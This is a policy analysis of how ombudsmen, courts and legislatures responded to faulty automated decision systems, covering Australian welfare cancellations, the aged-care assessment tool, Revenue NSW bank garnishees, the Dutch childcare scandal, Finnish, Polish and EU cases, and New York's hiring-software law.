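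The report also criticised the providers. Officials were overturning a high proportion of their decisions, yet DEWR had taken little action against them. In 2023–24, providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times, affecting 734,220 people. The Ombudsman contrasted the frequent penalties for job seekers with the near absence of penalties for providers.

DEWR thanked the Ombudsman and accepted the recommendations that concerned it, in DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

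### Compensation and new staff

By the second report, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, totalling A$936,124.80. The agencies had paid A$872,963.80 to 604 people, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). That averages A$1,445 each, close to four weeks of the main payment at its partnered rate (A$1,430), so the typical person got back roughly what the cancellation had taken and little or nothing for consequences such as missed rent or new debts.

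Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, made much the same criticism, saying the scheme forced people through unnecessary steps to recover back pay. The Ombudsman also found the agencies' approach unfair and unreasonable. The information for job seekers was vague and incoherent, and the instructions for officials were too complicated.

The government then announced A$44 million in its mid-year budget update, mostly for staff who would consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. This was about 50 times what the agencies had paid in compensation. The funding was the most substantial change in the episode, since it would provide the human judgment that Parliament had authorised in 2022.

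The Ombudsman deserves some credit, because the money came soon after the second report and addressed the fault described in the first. But the government had few alternatives, because the law required somebody to exercise discretion. The government could pay people to do that, keep the penalties switched off indefinitely, or ask Parliament to change the law again. Poxon argued that the extra staff would do nothing for the far larger number of people whose payments the providers suspend. He has a point, since about 106 times as many people had a payment suspended in 2023–24 as received a financial penalty.

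### Taking away the assessor's judgment

The aged-care case raises nearly the opposite legal problem to the benefit cancellations, where Parliament had given officials discretion but the software did not allow for it. The law gives assessors no discretion to correct a bad result from the Integrated Assessment Tool, so an assessor who leaves one in place is applying the rules as intended.

The government made the tool mandatory in November 2025. An assessor visits or telephones an older person and records her health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then assigns a funding classification, and another sets her priority for Support at Home, the programme that pays for care at home. The health department says the tool isn't artificial intelligence, because it applies rules set out in the *Aged Care Rules 2025* (HelloCare, 2025).

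Assessors expected to make the final decision. Under a May 2025 guide, they could accept or adjust the results, and the software had buttons for doing so. The department removed this function before the launch. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that officials later acknowledged at a Senate hearing that they hadn't consulted care providers or consumer advocates about the removal.

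By early June 2026, about seven months after the tool came into force, people had made 989 requests for a review of its decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the earlier system. The monthly rate had risen roughly tenfold, from 14 to 141. In the benefit cancellations, by contrast, the error lasted 17 months before anyone identified it. When a frail person gets a low classification, an experienced assessor or the person's family can tell that something is wrong.

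The department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not specified | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either changed or upheld. This doesn't mean that the tool is wrong 59% of the time, because people are more likely to request a review when they have a good case. The department counted more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at that pace the 989 requests would represent less than 1% of the assessments completed in seven months. This small share doesn't show that the tool is usually right, either. These figures would look much the same whether the true error rate was 1% or 20%.

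### An investigation that stopped short of the algorithm

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in mid-April 2026, and Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed it. Others were disappointed by its scope. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office would examine complaints about the tool but not directly investigate the algorithm, a distinction critics thought close to absurd.

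The report appeared on 26 October 2026, just over six months later. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a particular result, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The tool follows written rules, but a rule-based system is easier to explain than a learned model only if the agency publishes the rules in enough detail for someone else to apply them.

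The department had released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether independent specialists could use it to replicate the tool's results. Replication is a good practical test of transparency. An expert could apply the published rules to an older person's recorded answers and see whether they produced the same classification. If the expert couldn't replicate the result, a family would have little hope of showing that the tool had made a mistake.

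The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

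Liao reports that officials told senators the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout. This does not necessarily contradict the department's figures. Trying out the questions shows whether assessors can ask them and older people can answer them, but it doesn't show whether the formula turns the answers into the right level of care. Similarly, designers could use the 200,000 assessments to adjust the formula without learning whether its results match a good clinician's judgment, much as Epic had plenty of data for its sepsis model.

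Independent clinicians could test the tool directly by assessing a random sample of only 400 people without seeing its results. If they disagreed with the tool in 10% of cases, the margin of error would be about plus or minus three percentage points. Two clinicians would need to assess at least some of the same people, so that ordinary disagreement between clinicians isn't counted as the tool's error. But an ombudsman's staff would probably have to hire the clinicians, and the office would be moving from reviewing administration to evaluating care.

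Without such a test, the government could keep defending the tool. The responsible minister had said in March that it was "doing a good job", and the report gave no error rate against which to check that claim.

### The recommendation that the department only "noted"

The most important recommendation was for a law that would let officials overrule the tool when its result was wrong on clinical grounds or did not serve the older person's best interests. The department neither accepted nor rejected this, saying only that it had "noted" the proposal. Part of the reason may be that officials can't promise legislation on behalf of ministers and Parliament. But the department also objects to giving assessors this power, on the grounds that aged care funding is limited and a standard tool distributes it more consistently.

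This argument is serious because some assessors would be more generous than others, so two people with the same needs might get different amounts of care. If the total budget stays the same, a higher classification for one person could also mean a longer wait for someone else. The second half of the Ombudsman's test makes these problems worse, because more care is nearly always in an older person's best interests. A rule limited to clinically inappropriate results, with written reasons and a second official's approval, would be easier to defend.

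The department preferred a narrower escalation process for complex cases, in which assessors can change the information they enter but the algorithm still determines the funding. This helps if an assessor has ticked the wrong box, but not if the answers are all correct and the rules handle the person's condition badly.

Motor neurone disease, which can disable a person very quickly, was a problem of this second kind. The tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with the disease needed care, and on 3 June 2026 the government gave them a separate priority pathway. That pathway covers one diagnosis and came only after enough people had suffered for the pattern to become obvious, whereas an assessor able to override the tool could have helped the first patient.

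Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, correctly objects that an override would not repair the flaws that caused the wrong classifications, but records of overrides would help the designers find those flaws. If assessors replaced 2% of all results but 30% of the results for one disease, the department would know which rules to examine first.

### Who brought about the changes

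The sequence of events allows at least a rough separation of the Ombudsman's influence from everyone else's. For the two later systems, it looks like this:

| | Benefit cancellations, first report | Benefit cancellations, second report | Aged-care tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | DEWR's disclosure, then a complaint by ACOSS | Planned continuation of the first investigation | Complaints about the tool |
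| Time from opening to report | 6 months | 10 months | Just over 6 months |
| Main finding | Unlawful cancellations | Unfair compensation and poor supervision of providers | Unreasonable administration and too little transparency |
| Agencies' response | Accepted all seven recommendations | DEWR accepted those that concerned it | Department noted the override recommendation |
| Change before the report | Cancellations paused, reviews begun | Some compensation paid | Special pathways, some information about the algorithm published |
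| Change announced around or after the report | Training and a drafting protocol promised | A$44 million, mostly for human decision-makers | Review route for exceptional circumstances, independent review |

Lawyers did more than the Ombudsman to stop the benefit cancellations. They found the error, and their advice led DEWR to pause the decisions five months before the Ombudsman's office knew about them. No judge ordered the pause, but the department knew the decisions might not survive a legal challenge.

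The Ombudsman's main contribution was to establish publicly what had gone wrong. The investigation revealed the emails about "must" and "may", the missing Digital Protections Framework, the disparity affecting First Nations people and the defects in the compensation scheme. A department with something to hide would be unlikely to publish these. DEWR had made only a brief statement about the cancellations, in a notice with its quarterly data in November 2024, and its head did not give senators the figure of 964 until February 2025.

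Politicians and journalists probably had more influence over the aged-care tool than the Ombudsman did. An independent member of parliament was asking about "robo aged care" in February 2026, two months before the Ombudsman's investigation began, and 21 federal politicians later signed an open letter calling for human oversight. In July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026). The Greens co-sponsored the bill and are not a neutral source, but the Senate voted three months before the Ombudsman reported, so the report can't have caused the vote. In August the television programme *Four Corners* broadcast an investigation that, according to the Greens, showed that the tool's design underestimates people's needs. This allegation is more serious than anything the Ombudsman reported,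 and the office's investigation could neither confirm nor refute it.

The health department's publication of information about the algorithm is the change most likely to reflect the Ombudsman's work. The office must let an agency respond before criticising it, and in the benefits case Services Australia received a draft about five weeks before publication. If the office kept to a similar timetable, the health department already had the draft when it released the information on 6 October, 20 days before the report. The department may have wanted to answer the criticism about secrecy before the report became public. This is an inference from the dates, but statistics on accepted recommendations would not count changes that an agency makes before a report is published.

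In late October, even after the Senate's vote, assessors still had no legal authority to replace a result from the tool. Yesil recounts that in November a Senate committee, in its interim report, called for immediate legislation to give them that authority. The committee also blamed the tool for delays that had pushed people into hospital or residential care too early. It could draw on the recommendation the Ombudsman had published weeks earlier, although the Senate already supported the idea.

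The government expects to open its review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and the independent review of the tool is due to report in the first half of that year. If the new route lets a reviewer replace the tool's result, older people will gain part of what the Ombudsman recommended. If a reviewer can only correct the answers and rerun the algorithm, someone whose condition the rules handle badly will get the same classification.

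## When findings changed automated systems in other jurisdictions

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has been better at documenting faults in automated systems than at getting agencies to fix them. Systems in New South Wales, the Netherlands, Finland and Poland did change after findings by overseers, but some changes took about three years, and courts, politicians or other agencies usually contributed. The European Ombudsman asked for changes to the use of AI in assessing EU funding bids only in October 2026, so the result isn't known yet.

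### Money taken from bank accounts in New South Wales

Revenue NSW collects the state's taxes, fines and debts. If someone ignores repeated notices about a fine, the agency can send a garnishee order to their bank, which must hand over money from their account without warning them. Staff originally issued these orders by hand. The agency began sending them electronically around 2013 and automated the whole process in 2016. The number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW case study* (2021).

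Complaints to the state Ombudsman about the orders rose from 90 in 2013–14 to 220 the following year. Many complainants accepted that they owed the money, but complained because they had found out at a supermarket checkout that their account was empty, or because they couldn't buy a ticket home. Revenue NSW would refund $100 for hardship, and some of its staff told people to borrow from relatives. "Those people were not complaining to us about the use of automation," the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, said in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Greater transparency needed for Government’s use of machine technology in decision-making*. The complainants didn't know about the automation, and at first his office didn't either.

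By mid-2014 the NSW Ombudsman had suggested that Revenue NSW leave a minimum amount in each account and accept financial hardship as a reason for a refund. The agency did neither in 2014 or 2015. In March 2016 the Ombudsman opened a formal investigation, and five months later Revenue NSW began telling banks to leave people at least $447.70. It also stopped charging $65 for every order it sent and began considering people's circumstances when they asked for refunds. *Revenue NSW* (NSW Ombudsman, 2024) includes the agency's objection that another state department and submissions to a parliamentary inquiry on debt recovery had also raised the idea of a minimum balance. The minimum became law in June 2018.

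Complaints fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 40 in 2018–19, even though the agency was issuing more orders than ever. This is unusually good evidence that practice changed, because complaints should have risen with the number of orders if the minimum balance had made no difference. The minimum balance protected everyone, not just those who complained. Later falls are less informative because Revenue NSW suspended the system for long periods during the pandemic.

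The agency also responded by introducing a learned model in September 2018 to identify vulnerable people and exclude them from the orders. It trained the model on records of 60,000 people whom staff had previously judged eligible for a refund, and excluded anyone whose score exceeded 35%. Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96% accurate at finding people its own staff would have considered vulnerable. But if staff had mostly assessed people who asked for their money back, the model may be worse at recognising those who would never ask. Complaints about a system of fixed rules had thus led to a learned model whose design Miller left outside the scope of his later investigation.

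### Whether a computer can be satisfied

While it was dealing with the problem of hardship, the office began to doubt that the orders were lawful. The state's Fines Act allows an order only if the head of Revenue NSW, or an official acting for him, is "satisfied" that the law authorises enforcement. Between 2016 and early 2019, no official considered the orders before the system sent them. In December 2018, the office formally suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice.

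In March 2019, Revenue NSW added a human approval step. Each day an official received a summary covering thousands of people, with a traffic light for each rule, and approved the whole batch if the lights were green. The lights were almost always green because the software had already applied the same rules when it selected the names.

The office closed its investigation in May 2019, satisfied with the changes on hardship and with Revenue NSW's promise to check its system against new federal guidance. Six months later it asked the agency about legal advice. The agency had not sought any and thought the daily approval made it unnecessary. The office therefore commissioned an opinion from barristers James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, who advised in October 2020 that the original process had been unlawful and that the daily approval had not fully solved the problem. According to the advice, quoted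 in The New Daily (2021), the law could give this power only to "a someone", not "a something".

Revenue NSW received the opinion in November 2020 and reworded the summary in May 2021. Miller published the opinion in November 2021, and within about three months the agency had obtained its own legal advice and was rewording the summary again. In May 2023 Emmett advised that the system still did not comply. Revenue NSW suspended it around the end of that month, and Miller opened a second investigation in June. The state's Solicitor General then advised that the version in use since May 2022 was lawful, because the summary now explained each rule and required the official to tick a box confirming they were satisfied. Miller accepted this advice.

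His final report in April 2024 found that the system had been unlawful from January 2016 to March 2019. He called its use over the next three years "wrong" because the summary had not given officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions. He stopped short of calling those decisions unlawful because he had no direct evidence of whether officials had thought about them. Revenue NSW insisted they had. Records of how long each official spent on a list of several thousand names, if the agency kept any, could have helped settle the question.

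The NSW Government accepted all of Miller's recommendations on the day he published them. This was easy by then because the current system was lawful, the minister could blame the previous government for the old one, and none of the recommendations required the agency to repay anyone.

The changes that came from complaints about hardship probably helped people more than the legal changes did, because a minimum balance lets someone buy food. An official ticking a box may make an order lawful, but an official who approves thousands of names at once will rarely spare anyone the software has selected.

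### Dutch families who lost childcare benefit

In September 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped paying childcare benefit to about 232 families who used the same childminding agency. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), by the National Ombudsman's investigators van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), concluded that this treatment had been disproportionately harsh. It recommended that the authority apologise and offer the families some compensation.

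Officials had chosen to stop payments to the whole group while they looked for fraud, so the case is not a clear example of automated decision-making. But the authority also used a learned model to decide which benefit applications to check, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model had used nationality in a discriminatory way. The Ombudsman's investigators had documented one group of the authority's victims three years earlier, but their report covered how officials had treated these families, not the model.

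Ministers were defensive at first. In September 2017 they told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the authority's methods had suited the political climate of 2013 and 2014, when everyone wanted action against fraud. They conceded that individual parents had suffered some inconvenience, which was an understatement, since some had given up their jobs or gone into debt. Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (2017), an internal memo written a month after the Ombudsman's report, advised the ministry's junior minister on the legal consequences of apologising, evidently because officials thought that even an apology might be expensive.

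In its formal reply that November, the authority now accepted that officials should have checked whether the families were entitled to the benefit before stopping it (Belastingdienst, 2017). But the Ombudsman had to keep pressing. His staff met officials in January 2018, in a meeting the authority called constructive, and in April he was still asking about the apologies and how many families had appealed (Belastingdienst, 2018). Members of parliament also sent written questions, which the Tweede Kamer (2018) published with the answers in May.

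The authority had demanded that one family repay its benefit for 2014 because the family had not paid all of that year's childcare costs. On appeal, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, pointed out that the family had been unable to pay for September to December because the authority had suddenly stopped the benefit. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that after this ruling the Ombudsman again asked the junior minister, Menno Snel, to find a solution for all the families, who by then numbered 235.

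In the 2018–19 session a member told the Tweede Kamer that it had taken five years, six sets of parliamentary questions and reports by two ombudsmen, including the children's ombudsman, before the authority apologised. Journalists had meanwhile begun to uncover much wider wrongdoing. An official advisory committee recommended compensation for the original families in November 2019, more than two years after the Ombudsman had. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and in December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent. The government resigned the next month, by which time the scandal involved tens of thousands of parents.

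The Ombudsman had been right about compensation in 2017, but his report did not bring it about by itself. The report gave members of parliament an independent account of what had happened, which they could cite when ministers played the matter down. The sequence of events does not show whether compensation would have come later without the report.

### Finland writes new rules

Finnish law makes officials personally answerable for their decisions, so it was unclear who was responsible for a tax assessment that no official had made. In a decision on 20 November 2019, Finnish Deputy-Ombudsman Maija Sakslin criticised the tax administration's automated assessments for lacking a proper basis in law. She added that the rest of the public administration needed legislation too. Sweden had dealt with the question more simply the year before, with a clause in its general law on administration that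 allowed authorities to make automated decisions.

The tax administration could not fix this itself because only parliament could pass the missing law. By July 2022 the finance ministry had drafted a bill on automated decisions in taxation and customs and asked the Ombudsman's office to comment. In her response, Sakslin referred back to her 2019 decision (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamies, 2022). General rules for public authorities took effect in May 2023, almost three and a half years after that decision. They allow authorities to automate decisions that need no case-by-case judgment, and people can ask a human official to reconsider the result.

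Sakslin was not alone in wanting a law. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, whose opinions on bills carry great weight in Finland, had also objected to automated decisions in an immigration bill in 2019. Even if Sakslin had never investigated, a ministry that wanted to automate other decisions would have had to answer the committee's objections. The Finnish ombudsman also has more power than most, including the power to prosecute officials, but Sakslin didn't need to threaten anyone because the tax administration had good reason to want a law that would let it keep using its software.

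### Poland's constitutional challenge

Polish job centres began using a profiling algorithm in 2014. It calculated how employable each unemployed person was and put them into one of three categories, which determined what help they could receive. Supporters said this would standardise assessments nationwide and make spending more efficient, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. The data protection authority and the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil liberties group, criticised the scheme, as HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes.

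Poland's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, cannot order the government to change anything, but he can ask the Constitutional Tribunal to strike down a law. He did so in this case, arguing in *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal* that the 2014 law allowed officials to use personal data without adequate safeguards. Because he challenged the law itself, he did not have to find a complainant whose profile was wrong, or wait for someone who could afford to sue.

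In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously agreed with him in part (*The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). The judges struck down the provision that had left rules about the profiling to a minister, because the constitution requires parliament to set the rules for collecting personal data. They rejected his argument that people needed a separate right to appeal against their category, though this argument probably mattered more to people placed in the wrong category.

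The judges also let the unconstitutional provision stay in force for another 12 months. Parliament could have used that time to put the same rules into a statute and keep the algorithm, but the government abandoned profiling in 2019. The state audit office had criticised the scheme, and many job centres found it of little use, so the judgment seems to have hastened the end of a system with few defenders. The same judgment might have achieved much less against a system that saved the government a lot of money.

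### AI in the assessment of EU funding bids

A Polish company applied to the European Innovation Council's Accelerator programme, which funds innovative small businesses, in a round that closed in November 2023. After its bid failed, the company suspected that some of the outside experts had used AI to write their reviews. EISMEA, the agency that runs the programme, looked into this and confirmed that some experts had used AI to edit their text and research background information. The company complained to the European Ombudsman on 14 October 2025 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals*, 2026).

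The company complained that AI might have made the assessment of its bid unfair and that the experts might have disclosed its business secrets by entering parts of the bid into an outside system. It wanted compensation and clearer rules. In her opening letter, *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho declined to investigate the assessment of this bid, the alleged disclosure or the claim for compensation. She thought EISMEA had explained the assessment clearly, and she noted that the company could submit an improved bid.

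The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 into the rules on experts' use of AI. She included the European Commission because it had written some of those rules. She asked whether the institutions had assessed the risks, whether experts had to disclose their use of AI, and whether EISMEA ever checked for AI use without first receiving a complaint. The inquiry might therefore help every later applicant, but the complainant had little to gain from it personally.

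While the inquiry was under way, the European Research Council, another EU research funder, issued guidelines for its reviewers. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) allows them to use AI to polish their language or search for information on a topic. They may not use it to summarise or assess a bid, even on their own computer, or upload any part of a bid to an online tool such as ChatGPT. The guidelines may be unrelated to the inquiry, but they help in judging the Polish company's case. Both uses that EISMEA confirmed could be acceptable under these rules, provided that the experts typed in only their own words. Pasting in a paragraph from the company's bid would have breached the bid's confidentiality.

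A finished review doesn't show how the expert used AI. On 30 October 2026, Ombudswoman Anjinho asked the Commission to improve how it records experts' use of AI (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). Better records would help the next applicant who suspects a problem. But if the Commission relied only on experts' own declarations, it would mostly learn about harmless uses, because experts who have broken the rules have little reason to report it. Five weeks after the request, it was too early to say whether it had changed anything. The remedy is inexpensive and sets no obvious precedent for compensation, so a refusal would be more surprising than the Commission's refusal to reconsider releasing X's risk assessment.

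### Conditions that might explain an overseer's influence

These cases and the federal Australian ones suggest six conditions that might make an agency act on a finding. Each has some support, but none is necessary or sufficient.

| Possible condition | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear legal breach | Poland, Finland, the pause in Australian benefit cancellations | Dutch compensation (slow despite court rulings), the minimum balance in New South Wales (no finding of a breach) |
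| A cheap remedy | The daily approval in New South Wales | The Netherlands (only 232 families at first), Finland (needed new legislation) |
| An attentive parliament | Finland, the Netherlands after 2018 | Australia's aged-care tool (no override yet despite a Senate vote) |
| Press coverage | The Netherlands after 2018 | Robodebt in 2017 (heavy coverage, but the scheme continued) |
| Published follow-up | The legal opinion in New South Wales | The Netherlands in 2018 (repeated inquiries, no compensation) |
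| A credible threat of litigation | Poland, the pause in Australian benefit cancellations | New South Wales (little risk of a lawsuit, but the agency changed its system) |

The table omits the EU case because it has no outcome yet. The other cases are not equally strong evidence. The Finnish case, for instance, is weak evidence about parliaments because the remedy was a law, which only parliament could pass.

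A clear legal breach seems to help more in stopping a practice than in repairing its effects. Revenue NSW suspended its system within weeks of receiving Emmett's last opinion, the Australian employment department paused its cancellations after lawyers advised that they might be unlawful, and Poland gave up its algorithm. Officials who know that a practice is probably illegal take a risk each time they repeat it. But agencies can put off compensation, and the longer they wait, the fewer people may still be asking for it. The Dutch families waited more than two years after the Ombudsman's report, although courts had sided with them. The New South Wales government repaid nobody as a result of Miller's findings, partly because people whose orders were unlawful still owed their fines.

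Who identifies the breach also matters. Revenue NSW dismissed the Ombudsman's suggestion that it get legal advice, but changed the summary after receiving a barrister's opinion. An ombudsman who suspects that a system is unlawful can therefore gain a lot by paying for an opinion early. Miller's office had doubts by December 2018 but did not obtain an opinion until almost two years later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would have found this approach harder to use against the aged-care tool, because the law itself gave assessors no power to change the result.

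The immediate cost of a remedy can be a poor guide to how hard an agency will resist it, because it leaves out everyone else who could claim the same remedy. Paying 232 families would have cost the Dutch government very little. But if it had compensated them for losing their benefit without a proper check, other parents treated the same way could have asked for compensation too. In New South Wales, the minimum balance reduced what Revenue NSW could take on a given day, but people still owed the debt, so the state could collect the rest later.

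Parliamentary and press attention are almost impossible to separate in the Dutch case, because journalists relied on persistent members of parliament, who in turn relied on the journalists' findings. Attention also has to reach someone who can act. The Australian Senate voted to restore the aged-care override, but a bill must also pass the House of Representatives, and the government opposed the change. In Finland, the Constitutional Law Committee could obstruct bills that ministries wanted to pass, which probably gave it more influence than any amount of publicity would have.

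Following up was decisive in New South Wales. If the office had not asked about the legal advice in November 2019, the matter might have ended with the closed investigation. Publishing the opinion seems to have helped too. Revenue NSW had the opinion privately for a year without obtaining its own written legal advice, then obtained it within about three months of publication. The Dutch Ombudsman followed up several times, but the families still went without compensation. Following up can keep an agency from quietly forgetting a recommendation, but it does less when the agency doesn't want to pay.

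New South Wales is the best evidence that an agency may change its system even when it has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Miller considered the risk of a legal challenge "quite remote", because somebody who proved that an order was unlawful would still owe the fine and Revenue NSW could collect it again. He argued that this made oversight by an ombudsman more important, which is plausible. Lawyers may find a breach without an ombudsman's help if people can sue for large sums, but a complaint may be the only practical way to get anyone to investigate when each person stands to gain a few hundred dollars at most.

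### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 possible combinations, and there are fewer than ten cases. Several conditions also tend to occur together, because a clear breach attracts lawyers, a lawsuit attracts journalists, and newspaper stories attract politicians. Even a much larger set of famous cases might therefore not show which conditions mattered. Hindsight could also distort judgments about whether a condition was present. It is easy to call the Dutch parliament attentive after it brought down a government, but it would have looked much less attentive in 2017.

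The way such cases become known is a more serious problem. Suppose that 50 of 100 findings receive press coverage, and that agencies act on 25 of those and 25 of the rest, so coverage makes no difference. A researcher finds all 50 publicised cases but only ten of the others, which ombudsmen described in annual reports as successes. In her sample, agencies acted on 50% of the publicised findings and 100% of the unpublicised ones, so she might conclude that ombudsmen should avoid journalists. If ombudsmen instead reported only their failures, the bias would be reversed.

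A sounder study would draw findings about automated systems at random from the internal records of several ombudsmen, including complaints they settled privately. It would need several because probably no single office has enough of these cases yet. To avoid hindsight bias, the researchers who judged which conditions were present would not know how the agency had responded.

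## Whether people harmed by automated decisions notice and complain

The people who complained about Revenue NSW knew that their bank accounts were empty, even though they did not know that a computer had issued the order to take the money. By contrast, a job applicant whom hiring software ranks below less qualified candidates may never learn that anything went wrong. An ombudsman can therefore learn much less from complaints about a system when few of the people it harms notice the harm.

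### From harm to complaint

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes three steps from an injury to a demand for a remedy. "Naming" is recognising that an experience has been harmful. "Blaming" is holding somebody else at fault and believing that something could be done about it. "Claiming" is telling whoever is responsible and asking for a remedy. In the paper's example, shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years took trouble breathing for granted. They named the injury when they began to see their condition as a problem, and moved on to blaming when they held their employer or the manufacturer responsible for it.

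A complaint to an ombudsman usually requires a further step, because the agency comes first. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 10,000 people. Of those who realise it, 20% complain to the agency, and 10% of those go on to the ombudsman. These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the first step:

| | If 30% realise | If 1% realise |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | 10,000 | 10,000 |
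| Realise that the refusal was wrong | 3,000 | 100 |
| Complain to the agency | 600 | 20 |
| Reach the ombudsman | 60 | 2 |

An ombudsman who received 60 complaints about the same kind of refusal would probably connect them. Two complaints could easily go to different staff in an office that receives 26,000 a year, and if people decide independently whether to complain, there is about a one in seven chance that none arrives. The few people who notice a hidden harm may be unusually well informed or persistent, so more than 20% of them may complain to the agency. But even if all 100 did, only ten cases would reach the ombudsman.

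Making it easier to reach the ombudsman does little for people who never complain to the agency. If all 20 people who complained to the agency went on to the ombudsman, he would still see only 20 of 10,000 wrong refusals. Felstiner and colleagues thought most potential disputes end early, before any institution hears of them. They suspected that reforms such as small claims courts and free legal services mainly help people who have already recognised their problem, and so might widen the inequality they are supposed to reduce. A better online complaint form could have the same effect.

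### Losses that people can and cannot see

Automated systems cause harms that differ a great deal in how visible they are.

| What happens | Does the person know she has lost something? | Can she tell that the system was at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit payment stops | Yes, at once | Sometimes, if the agency explains the decision |
| A frail person gets too little funding for care | Usually, or her family does | Often, if an assessor disagrees with the result |
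| A company lays off a worker | Yes | Only if the employer reveals how it chose |
| Hiring software ranks an application low | She knows she was unsuccessful, but not that the ranking was wrong | Rarely |
| A website never shows her a job advert | No | No |

The rapid rise in review requests about Australia's aged-care tool fits this pattern, since families could compare the result with the person in front of them. Laid-off workers also know they have been harmed, but they may not know the cause. Employees have sued Meta, alleging that it relied on discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees' lawsuit* (2026) reported that showing software was to blame will be much harder for them than identifying the injury.

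A rejected job applicant can't tell from the rejection alone that software treated her unfairly, because rejection is normal. If 200 people apply for one job, even a perfectly fair system will reject 199 of them. To have a reason to complain, she would need to know how the software scored her and how it scored people like her.

Complaint totals can mislead anyone who uses them to compare systems. A benefits system that harms 1,000 people may well produce more complaints than a hiring tool that harms 50,000.

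### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, tries to expose hidden bias in software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that they use it. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, notes that enforcement relies on complaints. Job seekers cannot sue under the law, and it gives the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) no power to look for breaches on its own initiative.

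For the study, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Even with training, the students found the search slow and frustrating. They clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without success, and many of the documents they found were something else, such as a diversity statement.

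These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software but only one may need to have it audited, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or isn't covered by it. Some employers may also have sent notices directly to applicants, which the students would have missed because they did not apply for any jobs.

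Employers have good reasons to keep an unfavourable audit to themselves. The audits report an "impact ratio", the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Local Law 144 does not forbid low ratios, but publishing one could help somebody sue under other laws, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry told researchers that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8. Some described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

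When an employer breaks the law by not notifying an applicant, she has no reason to think that software assessed her, so she lacks the information she would need to report the violation.

### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints about such tools between July 2023 and June 2025, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, say only that there were "very few".

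Part of the problem was 311, the city's telephone line for non-emergency services. When the auditors called it posing as people with a problem about a hiring tool, the city misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate reports that the auditors made 12 test calls, and that operators sent eight to the state's labour department and one back to the employer.

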